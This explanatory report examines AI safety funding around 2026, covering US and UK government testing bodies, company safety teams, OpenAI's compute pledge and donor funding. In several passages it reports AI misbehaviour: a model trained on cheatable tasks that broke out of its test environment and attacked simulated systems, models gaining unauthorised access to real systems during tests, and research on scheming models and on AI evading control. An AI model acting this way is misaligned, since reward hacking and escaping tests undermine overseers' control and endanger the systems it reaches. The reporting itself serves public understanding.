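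### The 2027 budget

Even if H.R. 9363 becomes law, the centre will get no extra money until Congress appropriates it. In April 2026, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) urged the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee to fully fund NIST's AI work. In May, the committee passed its bill for the Commerce Department and science agencies by 32 to 28, according to AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026). The bill would give NIST's laboratory programmes $725 million, slightly less than even the president had requested. An increase for the centre within that sum would leave less for NIST's other laboratories.

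The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version on 12 November. It includes $1.1 billion for NIST, but the published summary gives no separate figure for the centre.

Congress had not passed any of its regular spending bills by 1 October, when fiscal 2027 began. A stopgap law funds the government until 11 December, largely at 2026 levels, according to a Congressional Research Service analysis cited in The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). The centre therefore started the fiscal year without the requested increase. In November, Congress had still not agreed on total spending, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House*.

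### Federal research grants

The government also supports AI safety through research grants. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university science, has a joint programme called AI Forge with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The president's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had called for DARPA to lead work with the NSF and the centre on interpretability, methods of controlling AI systems and the systems' resistance to attack.

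Published budget totals don't separate AI safety grants from other research, so it is hard to say how much federal grant money goes to the field. The overall NSF budget shows only how much room there is for such grants. The president proposed cutting it by 57% for fiscal 2026, and Congress refused. He proposed a 54% cut for fiscal 2027. The House committee's bill would cut it by 20%, while the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would hold it at $8.8 billion. If the House version prevails, safety researchers will compete for grants from a smaller pool, unless the NSF protects their field.

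University researchers may get some help with computing power. The House Science Committee voted 29–0 in June 2026 to make the National AI Research Resource permanent. This pilot programme started in 2024 and gives academics access to computers and data that only large companies could otherwise afford. Obernolte said its purpose is to help researchers "develop safe and trustworthy AI", but it supports AI research in general, including work that makes models more capable.

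### Directors, staff and unpublished tests

The centre's staffing problems began before it was first renamed. Its founding director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. Later that month, journalists reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss as many as 500 probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires. The centre was especially vulnerable to these cuts because it was new and so had many such employees. It is unclear how many people it lost, and the number can't be inferred from its budget, which stayed flat.

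In April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over as the centre's director. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Chris Fall then led the centre for a few months before he resigned. In November 2026 it still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was also running it.

Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI, led AI safety at the centre in mid-2026. His new seat on the OpenAI Foundation's board would be hard to combine with testing OpenAI's models for the government. The Associated Press also reports that other people have left, but doesn't say how many.

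Replacing such people is difficult. Kratsios, the president's science adviser, has suggested recruiting specialists for temporary "tours of duty", according to FedScoop. This would let them return to better-paid jobs after a few years, but the centre would have to keep training newcomers. H.R. 9363 also caps how many "critical technical experts" the centre can hire. Obernolte proposed lifting the cap but withdrew that amendment too, because he didn't know what the right number was. The Senate bill would make it easier for the government to hire AI specialists.

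More money would help with salaries, but it probably wouldn't repair the damage from Burns's removal. Researchers who leave an AI company to join the government now have reason to fear being dismissed within days because of where they used to work. People with recent experience at frontier developers are among the most useful recruits for a testing centre.

The centre has also become less open. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. It gave no explanation, and the removal doesn't prove that the agreements ended. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of AI models. In August members of Congress began asking why. In November the White House didn't answer specific questions from the Associated Press about the centre.

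Without those reports, outsiders can't easily judge the centre's work. Transformer compared the safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published for their GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable models. The documents list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. The centre may have found little, or it may have given its results privately to the companies or to other officials.

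Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer in mid-2026 that it was still testing frontier models and doing research as before. Transformer described the centre's technical staff as some of the best in Washington. In October the AI company Scale published DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with the centre. The benchmark should help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). DualChem is a tool for measuring risk and doesn't replace reports on what the centre has found in particular models.

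### Closer to the White House

In October 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre, according to a Reuters summary carried by CNA. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

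The administration justifies the move by saying that poor coordination with the Commerce Department kept the centre's leaders too far from decisions about AI. The decision to impose export controls on Anthropic's models supports this argument, because the centre had relevant test results but people elsewhere in the government made the decision. Officials who work beside the president's advisers would have a better chance of being heard.

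Closer ties might also bring the centre more money. Kratsios told Congress in July 2026 that it "can certainly benefit from more resources", and he would now have a direct interest in its success. He also seems to have broadened his view of its purpose. Early in the year he wanted it to concentrate on writing standards, NIST's traditional work, but in July he also stressed testing. OpenAI has also asked for more funding for the centre, and lawmakers from both parties agree. However, the White House has limited influence over the budget, because Congress has to approve any increase.

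Critics of the arrangement worry that political advisers could change or suppress findings that embarrass the AI industry. The centre has no legal independence to prevent this. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a test result, but the administration has already removed one director and stopped the reports. The centre is also small and has no permanent director, so moving three senior people could weaken its management.

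Some members of Congress have discussed moving the centre to another department, such as Energy or State. Its current department, Commerce, exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with finding that a profitable product is dangerous. The Energy Department has national security experience and supercomputers that could run large tests. H.R. 9363 would order a study of whether to move the centre from NIST to another part of the Commerce Department or make it a separate agency within the department. Moving the centre out of Commerce might reduce the conflict with economic policy, but the centre would still answer to the president.

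## Did Britain and other governments cut back on AI safety?

Britain planned to cut UK AISI's budget by about 9% from April 2026, but in October 2026 it announced an extra £120 million, which should more than reverse the cut. The institute stopped working on bias in 2025 but continued its research on loss of control. The international network of such institutes lost some American support that year but continued to operate.

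### A new name and a narrower remit

Britain gave its Frontier AI Taskforce £100 million in 2023. This was a starting sum, not an annual budget, so it is a poor baseline for judging later funding. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute later that year. Peter Kyle, then the science minister, announced its new name, the AI Security Institute, at a conference in Munich on 14 February 2025.

Kyle (2025), in *Letter AI Security Institute*, told the chair of the Commons science committee that the institute's new name was meant to reflect a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The UK government also set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office and said that the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech".

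Whether this was a cutback depends on what counts as AI safety. People who worry mainly about discrimination by AI systems lost a public body that might have studied it, while people who worry about losing control of AI lost much less. The AI Security Institute's website still lists research on alignment, on overseeing systems that may be misaligned, and on whether AI can copy itself or evade human control. The institute also studies how AI could manipulate people's views, which goes beyond crime and national security. In March 2026 the AI minister told Parliament that many experts take the possible loss of control seriously and that the institute was researching it (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

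### The planned cut

In June 2025 the government's Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets for several years, gave the institute £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The sum sounded like a large increase. That October DSIT (2025), the science department that then housed the institute, published the yearly figures behind it:

| Financial year | Planned budget (£m) |
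|---|---|
| 2025/26 | 66 |
| 2026/27 | 60 |
| 2027/28 | 60 |
| 2028/29 | 60 |
| 2029/30 | 60 |

The £240 million covers the last four years at £60 million a year, £6 million less than in the first year. Inflation would make the loss larger. If prices rose by 2% a year (a rate chosen for illustration), the £60 million in 2029/30 would be worth about £55 million in 2025/26 prices, 16% less than the £66 million for 2025/26.

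DSIT planned to increase its total research budget faster than inflation, so general austerity doesn't explain the cut. Only two of the nine organisations and programmes in its table were due to receive less in 2029/30 than in 2025/26: the institute and Britain's contribution to European Union programmes, where a temporary guarantee scheme was ending. The budget of ARIA, an agency that funds high-risk research, was due to more than double.

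Even so, the plan looks more like a freeze than a cut. DSIT said the money would "maintain current operations" and that all the figures were a guide, because it could move money between years and programmes. The institute also has priority access to a public computing programme worth over £1.5 billion, which is outside this budget, so the £60 million understates what it can use for research.

The older £66 million figure continued to appear after the cut was due to take effect. The institute's website still listed it in June 2026, and Mint used it in September when it called UK AISI the world's best-funded agency for testing advanced models.

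### The extra £120 million

On 24 October 2026, four days before the annual Budget, the finance ministry announced an "additional £120 million investment" in the institute to fund testing of new AI systems, research and technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The Budget confirmed the money, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

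The announcement doesn't say how many years the £120 million covers. It does give a period for another body, the AI Economics Institute, which will receive £23 million over three years. If the £120 million also covers three years and comes on top of the existing plan, UK AISI will have £100 million a year from 2027/28 to 2029/30. This is a reasonable guess, but other periods are possible:

| Period for the £120m | Budget in those years | Change from £66m |
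|---|---|---|
| 2027/28 only | £180m | +173% |
| 2027/28 to 2028/29 | £120m a year | +82% |
| 2027/28 to 2029/30 | £100m a year | +52% |
| 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £90m a year | +36% |

The new money would cover the £6 million annual cut for 20 years. It is also enough to make up for inflation. At 2% inflation, keeping the institute's purchasing power at its 2025/26 level until 2029/30 would take about £277 million over four years. That is £37 million more than the original plan, and the new money is more than three times this extra amount.

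The period the money covers matters more for how well the institute can use it. A single large payment could buy equipment or outside research, but using it to hire permanent staff would be risky if the budget were due to return to £60 million the following year. An increase over several years would be more useful because the institute competes with AI companies for specialists.

The increase followed a series of security scares. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had been involved in incidents during testing, and two days before the announcement, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in the programming language PHP, according to The Straits Times. The industry body techUK had also asked for more money for the institute in its Budget submission.

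### How much of the Budget was for AI safety?

The Budget's AI package came to more than £700 million. techUK counts over £415 million of it as AI security, including the institute's £120 million. Koopman (2026) reports in *Budget 2026* that the Budget also provided £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls. Added to techUK's figure, this makes about £455 million.

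A strict count of AI safety funding would include only about a third of the £455 million. That £160 million goes to the institute and the new unit, which deal directly with dangerous behaviour by AI systems. Another £130 million goes to cyber defence, partly to find weaknesses in important infrastructure using AI. The remaining £165 million is for biosecurity, including a £100 million laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. The cyber defence and biosecurity programmes could limit the damage if criminals misuse AI, but they don't test whether a model is safe or make it more reliable.

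The Budget also gave £140 million, slightly more than the increase for UK AISI, to the government's Sovereign AI programme, which backs British AI companies. The 2025 Spending Review had already promised the programme up to £500 million, about twice the institute's £240 million. Some of the new money will fund research on security and on assurance, meaning independent checks on AI systems. But the government's plan to develop a trusted market for such checks has no dedicated funding, according to techUK.

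### Six or eight times the American budget?

The US centre's loan probably accounts for most of the difference between Transformer's estimate of "almost six times" and the Associated Press's of about eight. Assuming an exchange rate of $1.33 to the pound, Britain's £66 million is about $88 million. The US centre has roughly $15 million in 2026 if its loan is counted, so Britain's figure is 5.9 times as large, which fits Transformer's estimate.

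Without the loan, the US centre has $10 million, and the ratio rises to 8.8. Using Britain's £60 million plan gives a ratio of exactly eight at this exchange rate, which would fit the Associated Press's lower figure. The choice of British budget year may therefore explain the rest of the difference.

The gap will widen if the American budget stays flat. At an average of £90 million a year, the British institute's budget would be about 12 times the US centre's regular appropriation. Even if Congress provided the $28 million that the White House has requested, the British institute would have more than four times as much.

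### Contributions from companies and other donors

The institute still supports research on long-term risks through the Alignment Project, which combines government money with contributions from OpenAI and others. Narayan described the project as a consortium distributing "up to" £27 million, so the figure doesn't show how much researchers have received.

Companies also contribute computing power. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia pledged computing worth $250 million over five years for British research on AI security, according to CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research*. This is $50 million a year, or about £38 million at the same exchange rate. That is well over half of UK AISI's planned budget, but it isn't an addition to that budget. Nvidia says most of the computing will go to the wider British research community, with a share for Imperial College London and two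 new laboratories, BOLD and SOFAIR.

It is hard to say how much of the pledge counts as AI safety funding. Nvidia says the computing is for research on the safety and security of AI agents, systems that can act on their own. But BOLD, led by Oxford, develops systems that learn and adapt, while SOFAIR, led by University College London, explores new open-source designs and cheaper ways to use AI. Both could make AI more capable as well as safer. The $250 million figure is Nvidia's own valuation, and the computing may cost Nvidia less to provide than customers would pay for it.

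The same caution applies to the new biosecurity laboratory, which OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits could be worth twice the government's £100 million, but the laboratory can't pay salaries with them. Researchers who rely on free models and computing also have a reason to stay on good terms with the companies that provide them. This incentive matters more for UK AISI, which needs OpenAI and Anthropic to cooperate so that it can test their models before release.

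### Reorganisation in Whitehall

The institute's place in government became less certain in July 2026, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT and moved science into a larger department that also covers business and trade. In the House of Lords, Lionel Tarassenko warned that any such reorganisation takes 12 months, which he compared to three generations of frontier models. He asked ministers to make sure UK AISI kept its momentum, according to Computer Weekly.

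The October increase partly counters his point, since the new government gave the institute more money within months of taking office. It doesn't show whether the reorganisation delayed hiring or research. The institute also had only an interim director in June 2026, Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ. But it had more than 100 technical staff and a direct route to the prime minister, whose AI adviser, Jade Leung, was also the institute's chief technology officer.

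### Did the international network collapse?

The network of safety institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. American support weakened soon afterwards, when the new administration kept its institute's staff away from the Paris summit. Nathan Benaich's claim in October 2025 that the network had collapsed was too strong.

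The other members kept working together, and in July 2025 they published the results of joint tests of AI agents, covering fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity. In December 2025, two months after Benaich's remark, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The new name also leaves out "safety" and suggests a more technical role. Shared testing methods are useful, but the network can't make a company change or delay a model.

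Safety became less prominent at the summits. The 2023 meeting at Bletchley was called the AI Safety Summit, the 2025 meeting in Paris the AI Action Summit, and the February 2026 meeting in India the AI Impact Summit. In India, one of seven working groups covered safe and trusted AI, while others covered topics such as science and economic development. Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, but the government complained that the text didn't address national security enough, so the refusal isn't good evidence that Britain had lost interest in AI risk.

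### Budgets in other countries

Most other governments started with much less money than Britain. Canada launched its AI safety institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. Singapore used an existing research centre as its institute. It had set up the centre with S$50 million, but not all of that was for AI safety because the centre also worked on privacy technology.

Staff numbers can be misleading in the same way. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they also enforced other parts of the EU's AI law and promoted the use of AI in Europe. Japan and South Korea placed their institutes inside existing public bodies, so the institutes' resources are harder to separate from those of their hosts.

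These figures describe the institutes only when they began, so they don't show whether public funding outside Britain and the United States rose or fell in 2026. At least one government was still expanding its work after the supposed collapse. In November 2025 Australia, which had joined the network without a dedicated institute, announced that it would create one.

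## How much do AI companies spend on safety?

No frontier developer appears to publish its total spending on AI safety. Outsiders can estimate it from team names, research papers and a few grants, but their estimates can differ several-fold depending on which work they count. The lack of published figures also makes promises hard to check. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a safety problem, and people who knew the work of the main team on that problem say the team never received anything close to that.

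### What the companies disclose

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on safety and includes a survey of their practices. The institute asked each company to name its technical safety research teams and give the approximate number of full-time technical staff in them. Only the Chinese company Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for a team that works on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from getting round a model's restrictions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but didn't say how many people work in them. The published answers show no entry for Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The other four companies, including Elon Musk's xAI, didn't answer the survey at all.

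The survey's questions about safety practices did not cover budgets or computing power, so companies that gave no spending figures were not refusing to answer. Still, the largest developers did not give a headcount, which is the easiest of these figures to provide.

The institute also counted published papers on extreme risks from AI and looked for support for outside researchers:

| Developer | Technical safety staff | Papers, 2024 | Papers, 2025 | Papers, Jan–May 2026 | Support for outside research |
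|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Teams named, no number | 11 | 20 | 8 | Fellowships; model credits, usually $1,000 |
| OpenAI | Teams named, no number | 12 | 9 | 5 | $7.5m grant; model credits up to $1,000 |
| Google DeepMind | No answer shown | 11 | 9 | 7 | Fund of $5m–$15m a year |
| Meta | Teams named, no number | 5 | 1 | 3 | No grant programme found |
| xAI | No survey response | 0 | 0 | 0 | No grant programme found |

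The five companies published 39 of these papers in 2024 and 39 in 2025. Anthropic's output nearly doubled, while the other three active companies published less. These counts are a poor guide to spending, because a paper can take two people a month or twenty people a year, and a company may not publish its most useful findings. The list also changed compilers, with Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran a project called AI Lab Watch, collecting the papers up to July 2025 and the institute's staff adding later ones.

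The grants are the only sums of money in the table, and they are a poor guide to internal budgets. OpenAI's $7.5 million is its contribution to the Alignment Project, the British fund described earlier. When OpenAI announced the grant, it argued that frontier developers are well placed to do research that needs advanced models and a lot of computing power, while outsiders can pursue other ideas. On that reasoning, most of a company's safety money would go to its own staff and chips, and it doesn't report that spending.

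OpenAI's survey answers also mention the OpenAI Foundation's $1 billion pledge, which belongs with charitable funding.

### Safety, product or both?

Much of what AI companies do to prevent harm also improves their products. The usual way to train a chatbot to follow instructions is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) lists this among the company's techniques for aligning AI. It also makes a chatbot useful enough to sell, so a company could count the cost as spending on safety or on product development.

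Spending to secure a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, is also hard to classify as safety spending or ordinary business spending. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without its safeguards, perhaps to attack computer networks. But the weights are also expensive to produce, so any company would protect them, whatever it thought about AI risk. Anthropic lists security alongside alignment, safeguards against misuse and policy work as areas in which it must improve its preparedness for more capable AI.

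Routine quality control can matter for safety. AI companies train models on large collections of practice tasks, and some tasks have faults that let a model earn rewards by cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an overhaul in which the company flagged more than 10% of the tasks in its training mix. The problems ranged from opportunities to cheat to tasks that didn't work. Fixing them should make the model better at ordinary jobs.

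Cleaning up training tasks also seems to make the model less dangerous. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that allowed cheating, then put it through simulated cybersecurity tests. The model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other simulated systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, didn't misbehave to the same degree. This is good evidence that cleaning up training tasks is safety work, although it comes from the company's own experiment and Anthropic doesn't claim that cheating is the only cause of such behaviour.

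One way to separate safety spending from other spending is to ask what a company would do if it cared only about profit. Research into whether a future model might deceive its overseers would mostly count as safety, because it brings in little revenue in the short term. Training a model to follow instructions would mostly count as product development. Security spending should count only when it buys more protection than a purely commercial company would want. This test makes sense in principle, but outsiders can't observe what the company would have done otherwise, and its own managers may not know.

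A narrow definition of safety spending misses work that prevents real harm, but a broad one lets a company raise its safety total by relabelling engineers it already employs. The institute tries to limit this problem by asking companies in its survey to distinguish immediate product safety from longer-term research, which is more informative than a single total.

### How outsiders estimate the total

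Without accounts, outsiders usually start with people. They look through author lists, research agendas, job titles and staff profiles, and guess how many employees work mainly on safety. They then multiply by the cost of employing one person and add computing power:

safety spending = (safety staff × cost per person) + safety compute + outside grants and contracts

In a Bloomberg opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) suggests that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. She calls the investment in them "a rounding error" beside the money for making systems more powerful. She acknowledges that her estimate is rough. A headcount can also leave out people who spend part of their time on safety, and it doesn't measure spending on computing power.

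This example uses invented figures to show how much the definition of safety spending matters. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees and spends $10 billion a year on computing power. Each researcher costs $1 million a year, including shares, and each other specialist costs $600,000.

| Work included | Staff | Staff cost | Compute | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research and tests for dangerous abilities | 100 researchers | $100m | $50m (0.5%) | $150m |
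| Plus misuse safeguards, monitoring and policy | 200 specialists | $120m | $100m (1%) | $370m |
| Plus security | 200 specialists | $120m | Negligible | $490m |
| Plus training models to follow instructions | 200 researchers | $200m | $500m (5%) | $1,190m |

The company's safety spending is $1.2 billion under the broadest definition, about eight times the $150 million under the narrowest, even though its activities are the same. Safety staff make up 2% of its workforce under the narrowest definition and 14% under the broadest. A critic could quote the lower total, and the company's press office could quote the higher one.

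Even with an agreed definition, the total depends on assumptions about cost. If alignment research used 2% of the company's computing power instead of 0.5%, the narrowest total would double to $300 million. If each researcher cost $2 million, the total would be $250 million. Pay is hard to estimate because AI companies give staff large amounts of stock. If an estimate values those shares at the current price, a jump in the company's valuation can be mistaken for higher safety spending.

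Compute is the hardest part of safety spending for outsiders to estimate. There is some public evidence of a team's size but usually none of its chip allocation, and two teams of 50 people can use very different amounts of compute. Some safety compute also grows automatically as the models are used more. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that an AI monitor, running at its highest reasoning effort, reviews the work of its standard internal coding agents. If those agents do twice as much work, the monitor has about twice as much to review, so the company would spend more on safety without necessarily becoming more cautious.

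Job adverts give outsiders some idea of which projects a company is expanding. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found adverts for seven robotics jobs at OpenAI and nine at Google DeepMind. But adverts cover only planned hires, so outsiders can't use them to count the safety researchers a company already employs.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team aimed to work out within four years how to control "superintelligence", meaning AI much smarter than humans. OpenAI's method at the time relied on people judging a model's answers, which the company expected to fail once models became too advanced for people to supervise.

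The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as good as a human one, and run it on vast amounts of computing power. The team would use AI to help people judge difficult work, search automatically for bad behaviour, and train deliberately misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them. All of this would need a lot of chips, so the plan depended heavily on the compute the team had been promised.

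OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. The pledge covered only compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the amount would stay the same however much the company bought later. Many people took it to mean a fifth of the company's computing power, which would have been much more.

It was also unclear how OpenAI would spread the compute over the four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) quotes a source who said the team never learned whether to expect 20% each year, 5% each year, or very little until the fourth year. If OpenAI had 100 units of compute in 2023 and its annual supply doubled each year, it would have 1,500 units over four years. Giving the team 20 units a year would take 80 units, or about 5% of the total, while 5 units a year would take 20, or 1.3%.

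Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between. According to these sources, Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, told the team that its requests had been turned down, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, helped make the decisions. The team published some research, including a December 2023 experiment in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of chips held back its more ambitious ideas.

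The sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, who was soon reinstated. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the person best able to argue for its share of chips. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start. If so, the boardroom dispute can't be the whole explanation, and OpenAI may never have given the pledge much priority.

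Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to his questions. The sources' account is still credible because Leike said much the same publicly when he resigned in May 2024. He wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

It is harder to show that OpenAI broke the exact terms of its pledge. In the announcement, OpenAI called Superalignment its main research bet on the problem but said it expected "many teams to contribute", so it could have also counted other teams' compute. More than three of the pledge's four years also remained when the team ended. But OpenAI didn't publish a calculation at the time showing it was on course. US senators later asked whether it would honour the pledge, and critics complained that its position remained unclear.

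### The end of Superalignment and later departures

Sutskever and Leike left in the same week of May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that the company was merging their work into its broader research.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded by thanking Leike and setting out a different approach. They wanted rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop", with more emphasis on models under development than on theories about future ones. There is a reasonable case for this, since researchers who work beside the people building a model can find problems earlier and get changes made. But a separate team has its own leader and budget, and can keep working on a distant problem when a product deadline approaches. Outsiders can also see when a company closes such a team, but are unlikely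 to notice if safety researchers scattered across other teams gradually move to product work.

Later that month, OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee and gave it 90 days to prepare recommendations for the board (Fortune, 2024). The committee could improve oversight, but it could not replace a research team with its own chips.

More researchers left OpenAI that summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit in April because he had lost trust in the company's leaders, told Fortune (2024) in August that he estimated nearly half of the staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had gone. That figure depends on whom he counted. Those who left included the co-founder John Schulman and Collin Burns, whose brief appointment as director of the US centre came two years later. Burns worked at Anthropic in between, so some of the expertise OpenAI lost stayed in the field.

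OpenAI still does alignment research. In its 2026 survey answers, it listed a Safety Systems group led by Johannes Heidecke and an Alignment group led by Mia Glaese. Their projects include automating alignment research, which was Superalignment's original plan, and detecting models that scheme against their developers. Without staff or compute figures, outsiders can't tell whether this work has grown or shrunk since 2023.

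Other companies have lost safety staff too. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four senior people who left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in one week of February 2026. They included Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, whose resignation letter warned that "the world is in peril". These resignations show what some insiders think of their employers, but they are weak evidence of lower spending because a company can hire replacements. The situation at xAI looks worse, because by July the Future of Life Institute could find no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

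### Anthropic's 150 engineers

In spring 2026, Anthropic temporarily reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers moved from training new models to working on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. The effort began in early April, but the company disclosed it on 31 August, in a post about incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests.

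Anthropic gave two main reasons. Its new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and its staff were using so many AI agents that older access controls no longer worked well. The engineers reduced the number of accounts that could reach model weights or customer data, and blocked outgoing traffic from computing clusters by default. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

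If the 150 engineers spent three months on this and cost $600,000 a year each, as in the invented company above, their time cost about $22 million. Counting them as permanent safety staff would give $90 million a year, four times too much. But the $22 million doesn't include the researchers or whatever Anthropic lost by delaying new features. That loss could easily be larger than the engineers' pay, and it would not appear in a safety budget.

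How much of the effort counts as AI safety is debatable, because any software company cares about reliability and privacy, and better security protects Anthropic's own property. But pausing most new features is a sacrifice that may help competitors, which makes it stronger evidence of Anthropic's priorities than a statement of principle would be.

In this work, Anthropic's engineers concentrated on the company's own systems, but the incidents it disclosed in July happened in a test environment run by another company, where someone had mistakenly left internet access open. Anthropic acknowledged that its monitoring had missed evaluations, and "third-party evaluations above all".

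## How does safety spending compare with total AI spending?

For every $1,000 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent on capital investment in 2025, donors gave about $1.40 to AI safety. If donors and companies follow their plans, that will rise to about $2.50 in 2026. Funding for the British and American testing bodies has fallen relative to the same companies' capital investment. These figures exclude AI companies' own safety spending, which is largely undisclosed.

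### The $133 million comparison

In October 2025, Nathan Benaich wrote that "all 11 major US safety orgs" would spend $133 million that year, less than frontier developers burn in a day. His launch essay for Air Street Press doesn't name the organisations or the developers, and it gives no figure for the developers' spending. Simple arithmetic shows how much they would have to spend for the claim to hold:

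$133 million × 365 days = $48.5 billion a year

The claim is true if the developers together spent more than $48.5 billion in 2025, in which case the 11 organisations would have spent less than 0.27% as much.

The word "burn" is ambiguous. Investors often use it to mean the cash a company loses after counting its revenue, and in that sense total spending would be higher than $48.5 billion. But a summary of the same report compares safety budgets with what leading developers "collectively spend in a single day", so Benaich probably meant total spending.

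The answer also depends on which developers he counted. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualised revenue of about $30 billion at the start of 2026 (Benaich, 2026, *State of AI Report 2026*). Annualised revenue scales up revenue from a recent period, such as a month, to a full year. Both companies were growing quickly, so their actual 2025 revenue was lower. To reach $48.5 billion between them, they would have had to spend at least $18.5 billion more than they earned, and they may not have.

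The claim is very likely true for the large developers as a group, including Google and Meta, but doubtful for OpenAI and Anthropic alone. Google and Meta are two of the four companies that together spent about $410 billion on capex in 2025, and 12% of that sum would be enough to reach $48.5 billion. Some of their capex pays for ordinary cloud services and other products, but only a very strict definition of AI spending would bring the total below $48.5 billion.

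OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate pledge averages $342 million a day. That pledge alone would seem to show that AI spending exceeds safety spending, though Benaich cautions in the 2025 report that announced data-centre capacity is not the same as operating capacity.

By late summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annualised revenue of $105 billion. Spending less than half of that would now be enough for the original comparison to hold. But the $133 million figure is also out of date. Coefficient's grant to Resolution alone was larger, although it may cover several years, and its grant to Redwood Research works out at about $35 million a year. If spending by the 11 organisations grew as fast as donors' plans for 2026 imply, it would reach about $435 million. The developers would then have to spend $159 billion a year for the comparison to hold.

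The $133 million was also only part of AI safety funding in 2025. The 13 donors in Manifund's table gave $566 million, more than four times as much. Part of the difference comes from multi-year grants, and the rest is money for recipients that Benaich's count probably excludes, such as groups outside the United States.

Benaich invests in AI companies, including the self-driving company Wayve and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs, which gives him no obvious reason to exaggerate how little money safety organisations have. If he did exaggerate, the more likely reason is that a striking comparison suits a launch essay. The essay also leaves out the details a reader would need to check the comparison.

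### What outside testers have to spend

The 11 organisations' average budget was about $12 million. That is close to an estimate based on staff numbers for METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI agents can work on their own. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 31 people at METR and 19 at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. If each person costs $300,000 to $600,000 a year, including overheads and computing, METR would need $9–19 million and Apollo $6–11 million.

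These figures are estimates, not published budgets. The true figures are higher if the list leaves out support staff, and heavy use of computing would raise them further. Even the upper estimates total only $30 million for both organisations. At $48.5 billion a year, developers would spend that amount in less than six hours.

FAR.AI's $30 million in commitments would provide $15 million a year over two years or $10 million a year over three, which is again close to the average for the 11 organisations. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* also lists Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the AI companies' joint safety fund as donors.

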